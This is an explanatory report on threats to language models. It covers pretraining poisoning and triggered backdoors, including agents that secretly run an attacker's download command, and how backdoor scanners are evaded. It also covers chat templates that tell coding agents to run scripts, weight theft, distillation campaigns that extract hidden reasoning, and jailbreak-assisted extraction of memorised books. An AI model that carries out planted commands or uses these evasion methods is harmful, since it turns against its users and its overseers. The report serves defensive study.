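The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so at that ratio the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger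 model. They ran every combination three times.

The backdoor was harmless. A model was supposed to produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. A rise of 50 already indicated visibly damaged text. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

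The number of documents needed was "near-constant" across model sizes, but their effect still varied. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the increases were much closer together across the four model sizes.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in the team's smaller experiments. In one, they trained an existing model to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, so that it obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents fine-tuned to make hidden tool calls.

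### Why dilution is a weak defence

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| | 600-million model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the attack required a 0.0035% share | 250 | About 5,400 |

In the experiment, adding clean text gave almost no protection against poisoning, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. If the attack had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 22 times as many documents for the larger model. A developer could have protected a model by adding clean text until that share was too small for the attack to work. Adding text from the public web can even help the attacker, who has more places to plant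 the same 250 documents.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. Getting a few hundred documents into the training data is harder for an attacker than writing them, and the attacker must commit to them before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Defenders benefit from this only if developers do inspect, with tools that can find a few hundred documents among billions of tokens.

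### What the study left open

The pretraining experiments did not cover harmful behaviours or models above 13 billion parameters. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which would appear in the victim's own request.

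The 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest model did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on capability tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

A share of 0.1% is still about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, with a different trigger that was harder to get working, and success fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4% in a single training run. The 250-document result should therefore not be generalised to every backdoor. Making an agent do something harmful, and keep doing it after clean training, seems to take far more documents. Neither study provides much evidence about the largest commercial models.

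### Source records and filtering

Developers can first guard against poisoning when they collect the data. If a developer records where each document came from, as ETSI's baseline requires for public training data, it can give less weight to sources that anyone can edit and remove a source that turns out to be bad. But the record cannot show that a document from a respectable site is hostile.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) suggest some uses for such records. Developers could filter readers' comments separately from the page they appear on, trust pages with open comment forms less, and compare older and newer copies of a page to spot text added in between. They did not test these ideas.

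The researchers measured how much poison ordinary filtering removes. They inserted comments into copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without touching any live website, and ran the pages through the filters used for an open training dataset. Only 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through.

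The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but only 7.2% of pages with their original comments survived, which is not much better, so the filters weren't detecting the poison. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference. It would catch the same text posted thousands of times, but an attacker could avoid it by varying the wording.

Filters for poisoned data have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 clean ones. The best setting missed most of the poisoned examples, and most settings found none. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines text and images, caught 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean data, averaged over 19 poisoned datasets.

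If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents, an attacker must plant 1/(1 − r) times as many. A filter that catches 50% raises the number from 250 to 500, and one that catches 98.4% raises it to about 15,600, which is a real obstacle. The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the documents to the filter. An attacker who can run a copy of the filter will plant only the documents that pass it.

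Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed unnatural strings, such as the gibberish in the 250-document study, but kept about two thirds of false claims written in normal prose.

### Further training on clean data

Later training does not always remove a backdoor that the developer missed. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor in a coding agent that survived both clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

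| Study | Planted behaviour | Before | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one brand, no trigger (1.3-billion model) | 19 points above a clean model | 2.6 points above |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Triggered action by a coding agent (7-billion model) | 100% | 40% after fine-tuning, 44% after reinforcement learning |
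| Hu and colleagues | Triggered command (4-billion model) | 92.0% after the first clean stage | 92.7% after the last |

The brand preference faded most, perhaps because it affected ordinary answers, which clean training can correct. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and clean data rarely contains the trigger. Larger models kept less of the poison's effect in Graf and colleagues' study but had stronger backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study.

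More specialised training may work better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Any backdoor removal from ordinary fine-tuning is a useful side effect, but developers shouldn't rely on it to clean a model.

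### Scanning a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. First, a poisoned model's attention focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable. Second, the model tends to repeat parts of the poisoned data when prompted in a certain way. Third, it often reacts to a fragment of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers.

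According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

The scanner needs the weights, so the example company could not run it on a rented model. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step, sampling text from the model, on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to it.

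Scanners, like prompt-injection detectors, can fail against attackers who adapt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads a model's weights without running it. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker trained the model to evade that particular test, the method failed in both cases, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

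In *ToxScreen*, the broadest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. No method reliably found every backdoor. Trying candidate words one by one did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates. Searching the same list for a two-word trigger would mean trying about 576 million combinations. The search is smaller if one word of a longer trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, as Microsoft saw in some models.

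Hughes and colleagues also noticed that poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general. An auditor who finds that a model is unusually easy to jailbreak therefore has a reason to examine it more closely, even without finding a trigger.

### Hashes, signatures and file formats

If an attacker can replace both a model file and its published hash on the download page, a user who compares the two won't detect the change. A digital signature is harder to fake because the attacker also needs the developer's secret key, or control of the system that signs. Both methods can detect changes made after release, but not a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, since a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor will sign the model in good faith.

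A model download can also contain ordinary malware. Some file formats let code run as soon as someone loads the model. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, and so does refusing to run code that comes with a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how code bundled with a fake model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, stole passwords and keys before the software had read any weights. One of the malware's three infection methods relied on users allowing bundled code to run.

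A model file that loads safely can still be dangerous to use. In November 2026 the security firm malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face, which people had downloaded 2,428 times (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The attackers had changed the chat template, a small script in the model file that prepares each prompt. Two of the models then began every reply with a command that would unpack and start a hidden program. The other three told coding agents to download and run a script. A check of the weights alone would have missed all five.

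### LiteLLM and the limits of signing

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies put between their applications and different providers' models. Version 1.107.0, released on 21 October 2026, contained malware that stole credentials. In its incident reports, LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the hackers had used stolen GitHub access tokens to submit and approve the release.

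Checking the signature or the hash would not have helped customers. Both checks confirm that a file came from the project's pipeline, which the attackers were operating that day, so the signature was genuine and the hash would have matched.

Signing could have worked against an earlier attack on the same project. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. They used it to steal a token for PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* explains that the project had not restricted Trivy to a specific version, and that the scanning step had access to long-lived release credentials.

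Those two versions never went through LiteLLM's normal release process. A customer who accepted only packages signed by that process would have rejected them, as long as the signing key was not among the stolen credentials, but few customers check for this signature. Specifying the exact version of each package is simpler, and it protected some customers. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reports LiteLLM's statement that users of its official Docker image were safe because the image does this.

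After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and published hashes for its audited releases (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)), but this did not prevent the October attack. Since November it has signed releases without a stored key, which leaves attackers no key to steal but would not stop them from getting a release approved. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from the maker of a competing gateway, recommends that no maintainer hold an upload token. This would have blocked the direct upload in March, but not the October attack, which went through the normal release process.

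In October, customers were better protected by staying on a known version and letting others try the new one first. LiteLLM withdrew 1.107.0 the same day, so a company that waited a week before updating would never have installed it. But waiting also delays security fixes by a week.

### Going back to a clean version

The October malware was only in version 1.107.0, so an affected company could return to its previous version within minutes. It then had to replace every credential the malware might have copied, because reinstalling would not make those credentials safe again.

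Rolling back a poisoned model is harder. Developers save copies of a model during training, but poison spread evenly through the data has no clear starting date. In the 250-document study, a copy from the halfway point would have been trained on about 125 of the documents, which may already be enough, since the backdoors usually appeared after 100 to 250. The developer would also have to find and remove the poisoned documents before resuming training, or the model would learn the backdoor again. Graf and colleagues warn that the only fix may be to retrain the model from scratch. A company that rents the model can switch to an older one, but this helps only if the older model was trained on cleaner data.

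### Document stores and agent memory

Poisoning a document store is quicker because it requires no training. If someone adds a false price list to the example company's files, the assistant may quote it the same afternoon. A single document can be enough. But the damage is easier to undo, since deleting the document stops the assistant from retrieving it. Scanning or signing the model does not help, because the model is working normally.

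The most useful measure is to control who can add documents. The company could keep suppliers' files apart from its own, label them as coming from outside, and save old versions so that it can restore the folder. It could also screen documents before the model reads them, but the simple methods are unreliable. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes comparing the perplexity of two parts of a document, on the theory that planted text is often clumsy. But *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that the planted posts in its tests were more fluent than the real ones, so a filter for clumsy text would have removed the real posts and kept the planted ones.

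Alternatively, a language model can judge each retrieved post. In the same study, doing this only for text written by the public increased the number of model calls by 7 to 11%. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, which exposes it to prompt injection.

An agent's memory needs stricter rules than a document store, because the agent itself writes to it. CoSnitch reached Copilot's memory through a web page, which suggests that an ordinary web user can poison an agent's memory, although Hu and colleagues count memory poisoning among the attacks that need greater access. Developers could bar an assistant from saving anything while it has outside text in its context window, or have it show the user each new memory and its source before keeping it. People will approve some bad entries, so they also need a way to see what the assistant has stored and delete it.

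## Distillation campaigns, stolen weights and the protection of models

Unlike poisoning, theft leaves the original model unchanged, so its developer may never notice. A thief who copies the weights from the developer's machines gets the exact model. Distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers, produces only an imitation, but it doesn't require breaking into the developer's network because the answers come through the same interface that customers use.

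### Five levels of attacker

How well a developer should guard its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer's measures would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Largest operation the level should stop |
|---|---|---|
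| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

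Insiders first appear as a threat at level 3. A firewall does little against an employee who can already open the file, so a developer needs different measures from that level up. Irregular's summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first set of detailed requirements for level 5. Its goal is security that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state operation, which is far weaker than a guarantee.

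Training methods and design know-how are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to them and notes that an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because stealing them requires moving large files.

### Encryption and narrow access

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, since a thief who copies them also needs the key. But the processor must decrypt the weights to compute an answer, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory.

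Confidential computing is meant to protect a model's weights while the model is running. The processor keeps the weights in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. A separate server sends the decryption key only after the hardware proves that the machine is running approved software. The protection can fail if there is a flaw in the hardware or in the approved software, which handles the decrypted weights.

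Nevo and colleagues recommend that developers use confidential computing, keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people access them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' own laptops, although developers are moving them into data centres. Restricting access slows down the developer's own researchers, who have to apply for permission and work on locked-down machines, but it hardly affects customers.

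### How long a weight file takes to leave

Weights are enormous compared with the text a model writes. A developer can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them, and Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. If a model has P parameters stored at b bytes each, and the connection carries r bits per second, copying the model out takes:

t = 8 × P × b / r

GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, and the company's unreleased GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weight files would be 750 gigabytes and roughly 3 terabytes.

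| Outbound rate | 750 gigabytes | 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 17 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 69 days | 278 days |

The cap must be high enough to carry legitimate traffic. Suppose a cluster of servers writes 100,000 tokens per second for its customers, at about four bytes per token, or 3.2 megabits per second. If the developer set the cap at exactly that rate, a thief would need the whole connection for 87 days to remove the larger file. Customers would get no answers during that time, so someone would notice the outage.

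A thief can shorten this delay. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter halves the time but somewhat reduces the model's quality. If ten clusters each hold a copy, the thief can take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Even so, the delay gives the developer weeks to detect, through monitoring, a theft that would otherwise take less than an hour.

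### Part of a production model for under $20

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that some weights can be obtained without entering the developer's network. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in query fees. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the length of its internal vectors) and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

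The final layer is a matrix that turns the model's internal vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's interface showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower a chosen token's score. The researchers could combine these features to reconstruct the full list of scores. Every list is the same matrix multiplied by a much shorter vector, so with enough lists they could calculate the vector's length and then recover the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates.

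The rest of the network stayed secret, so nobody could have run a copy of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack needed. That restriction also took a useful tool from some honest developers, because exact probabilities for a few chosen words make it easier to classify text, for example.

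### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

A model can be distilled from its ordinary written answers, without access to its exact probabilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

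| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it noticed huge volumes of requests on a few subjects, with repetitive wording and content well suited to training a model. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. Anthropic linked accounts to companies using network addresses and request metadata, and some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

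By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese labs, adding Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the first three. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

Other US developers also report distillation attacks. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions one campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in July and targeted the hidden reasoning of the company's models.

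The accused have said little in detail. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September as having no basis in fact or law, and called distillation a neutral, common technique.

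In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. These dates are weaker evidence against distillation than they seem. Customers were getting Fable back at the start of July, after the US government lifted export controls on it, so some people had used it earlier. A lab can also add distilled data late in training.

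But the official case has problems too. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies...* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at Anthropic's Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu gave up. The advisory also says that DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September of that year. None of this clears the companies, but the advisory is less reliable on which company took data from which model than on the general pattern.

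Some evidence doesn't depend on the accusers' private logs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, which show Chinese organisations using the output of US models to train their own.

### Why theft looks like ordinary use

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt similar to those used in the campaigns, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, so the prompt's purpose becomes clear only when it is repeated across hundreds of accounts.

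Spreading the work over many accounts hides much of that repetition. The table's figures for Alibaba's spring campaign come from a letter to US lawmakers described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's September report. The last column is a simple average.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
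|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

An office worker can easily send 26 messages a day, and an honest programmer whose coding agent calls the model at every step might reach 860. Some accounts in these campaigns will have been much busier than the average, particularly if they lasted only a few days before a ban.

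Some requests really were ordinary use. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. A filter that looks for artificial prompts would miss these requests because real people wrote them for their work. The forwarding also exposed customers' data. One engineer, who believed the assistant was Kimi, revealed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies.

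Labs can also buy conversations that other people have already had with a model. Proxy services, known as transfer stations, resell access to US models in China, and some keep their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Uren, Chinese users pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the services earn money from these conversations. The developer sees only someone using its product. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct campaigns easier to stop than this trade.

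### What each measure costs honest customers

Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. These accounts are meant for people with little money or track record, so the extra checks fall on the customers least able to cope with them. Uren reports that the grey market forges identity papers and, if the forgeries fail, recruits people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person.

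Identity checks also miss stolen access keys. If someone stole the example company's key, the account would still pass every check because it belongs to a real business. The company would have to pay for the thief's usage and might be banned. It can reduce that risk by replacing keys regularly and setting a spending limit.

Rate limits cap how much one account can use. They work against a thief with a few accounts, but a campaign's operators can respond to a lower limit by adding accounts. To stretch Alibaba's spring campaign from 45 days to 90 with the same number of accounts, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to an average of 13 exchanges a day, which would make Claude useless for most paid work. The US agencies suggest watching for accounts that use their full allowance immediately, or cheap subscriptions with company-sized traffic, but a start-up can show the same patterns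 on the day its product launches.

Looking for coordinated accounts is more promising, because campaigns cannot easily avoid patterns such as shared payment methods and timing. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. iFeng's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans entire networks, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

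The danger in screening for fraudulent accounts is flagging honest ones that resemble them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25,000 of a provider's 5 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 49,750 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged accounts are honest. A provider that bans them all automatically will lose customers. Having staff review every case is slow, and Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

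Developers can instead make the answers less useful for training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps make excellent training data. OpenAI and Anthropic now show summaries of the steps instead. To test the difference, OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on the full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to iFeng. A thief's model therefore learns less from summaries, though it still learns something. Summaries also make it harder for honest developers to understand why a model made a mistake.

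The hidden reasoning has leaked anyway. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered it by abusing a feature that lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning. In OpenAI's case, the operators obtained it by manipulating the model's interactions, without breaking the encryption. Both attacks exploited the model's own behaviour, as prompt injection does. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the text before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This blocks one common technique, but developers make the same kind of edit when they trim long conversations to save money.

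The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make those answers less valuable. This seems the worst option for customers flagged by mistake. Unlike banned customers, who can complain, they may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to spot such countermeasures, but most honest customers don't do this.

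### Sharing between companies and government action

A single provider sees only part of a campaign. Zhipu reportedly stopped targeting Fable because of its cybersecurity safeguards and moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which Zhipu's staff judged less protected. Strong defences on one model can therefore push attackers to a competitor's model or an older one from the same company. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want companies to compare activity across models, cloud platforms and resellers.

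Government action has mostly consisted of warnings. The White House accused China of an industrial-scale campaign in an April memo, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Uren was unimpressed by the promised response, which included information sharing and a commitment to "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. As of October, the US had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to restrict its models.

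A bill in the House of Representatives would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). Since 19 November, the US has required licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. This rule affects all training, whatever data is used.

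The best sign that the defences work is a delay at Z.AI. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, and one person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That is a single unnamed source, and the company did release GLM-5.4 that month. OpenAI's stated aim, as iFeng describes it, is to leave distillers with less data, at a higher cost and a slower pace, which is more realistic than stopping them.

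### Theft, breach of terms or normal competition

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called Moonshot's alleged distillation "stealing proprietary US technology". Several AI experts replied that a model's output has no copyright, so using it is not theft of intellectual property. Distillation is also routine. Anthropic itself says that developers regularly distil their own models into cheaper ones.

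Johnson points out that the US companies complaining about distillation are themselves being sued by writers, artists and media organisations, who say the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, accuses Anthropic of taking away the means others need to catch up. He spoke in June, before Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven labs.

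These objections concern what the labs did with the answers and don't excuse how some labs allegedly got them. Paying with a stolen card or using another company's access key wrongs the owner of the card or key, whether or not anybody owns the output. Copying weights from a developer's servers is also plainly theft, even though the developer still has its copy.

Without fraud of that kind, "breach of terms" is usually the better description. A lab that opens accounts under false names and trains on the model's answers breaks the provider's terms. But those terms bind the account holder, and a lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to them. The provider would then need another legal ground to take action against it.

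Anthropic also makes a security argument that does not depend on ownership. It says a distilled model does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and that dangerous abilities can carry over even when the harvested conversations hardly mention them. If so, distillation adds to the number of capable models without safeguards. But a lab would also add to that number if it trained an equally capable model without safeguards and without anyone else's output, so the argument is about safeguards on powerful models in general.

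The House bill would leave the question to NIST, which would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing of open models. A definition based on fake accounts and stolen keys would be fairly easy to apply, but it would not cover the trade in saved conversations. A definition based on training with another company's output would cover that trade, but it would also cover much research that nobody has called theft.

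## VaultGemma and the measures against data leakage

A language model can leak pieces of its training text, including text that nobody meant to publish. Google tried to prevent this with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one piece of training text can affect the finished model.

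That limit applies only to training data. An assistant can also leak the documents it retrieves, the messages users type and its hidden instructions, and a company needs other measures to protect those.

### How a model repeats its training text

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that a model's weights store statistical relationships learned from the training text, not files, and that some of these relationships are strong enough for the model to generate the original text again. Training on a passage raises the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the passage appears often in the training data, those probabilities can approach 1. A model that gives every correct token a 99% probability will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per token, the figure is 0.5%.

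Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They call it extraction when a user deliberately makes the model generate such a copy, and regurgitation when the model generates one regardless of what the user intended.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% of the book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The count included only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which rules out chance matches. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak. Each figure comes from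 a single run, with different settings for each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

Open models vary just as widely in how much they memorise. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorisation of 200 books in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* and found that some models had memorised a few of them whole.

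Language models can reveal personal data from private emails, even though most private letters are not repeated across the web as famous books are. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test on GPT-J-6B, an older open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Given 5,000 almost empty prompts, the model produced 374 distinct email addresses from those emails. The researchers checked the addresses against the training data because models also invent strings that look like addresses.

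Training a model to refuse requests for memorised text can hide the text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers gave a book's plot summary to two versions of GPT-4o. The ordinary version wrote new text that fitted the summary, but a fine-tuned version reproduced long passages of the book verbatim.

### How many repetitions it takes

The example company would face this problem if it fine-tuned a model on its own correspondence. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came just before each address or number and checked whether that address or number appeared in the reply.

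Llama 3.2 1B returned 64% of the items repeated ten times, and Gemma 2 2B returned 88%. Gemma 3 1B returned almost none of the items repeated ten times but 62% of those repeated fifty times. The company therefore cannot assume that one number of repetitions is safe for every model.

Removing duplicate documents before training helps, but it would miss a customer's phone number repeated in the signature of fifty different letters. The company could also replace phone numbers and addresses with placeholders. Software finds these details fairly easily because they have a regular format, but it has more trouble with a sentence that describes someone's illness.

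### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two training runs whose data differ in one item. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomized training procedure, D and D′ are the two datasets, and S is a set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every S.

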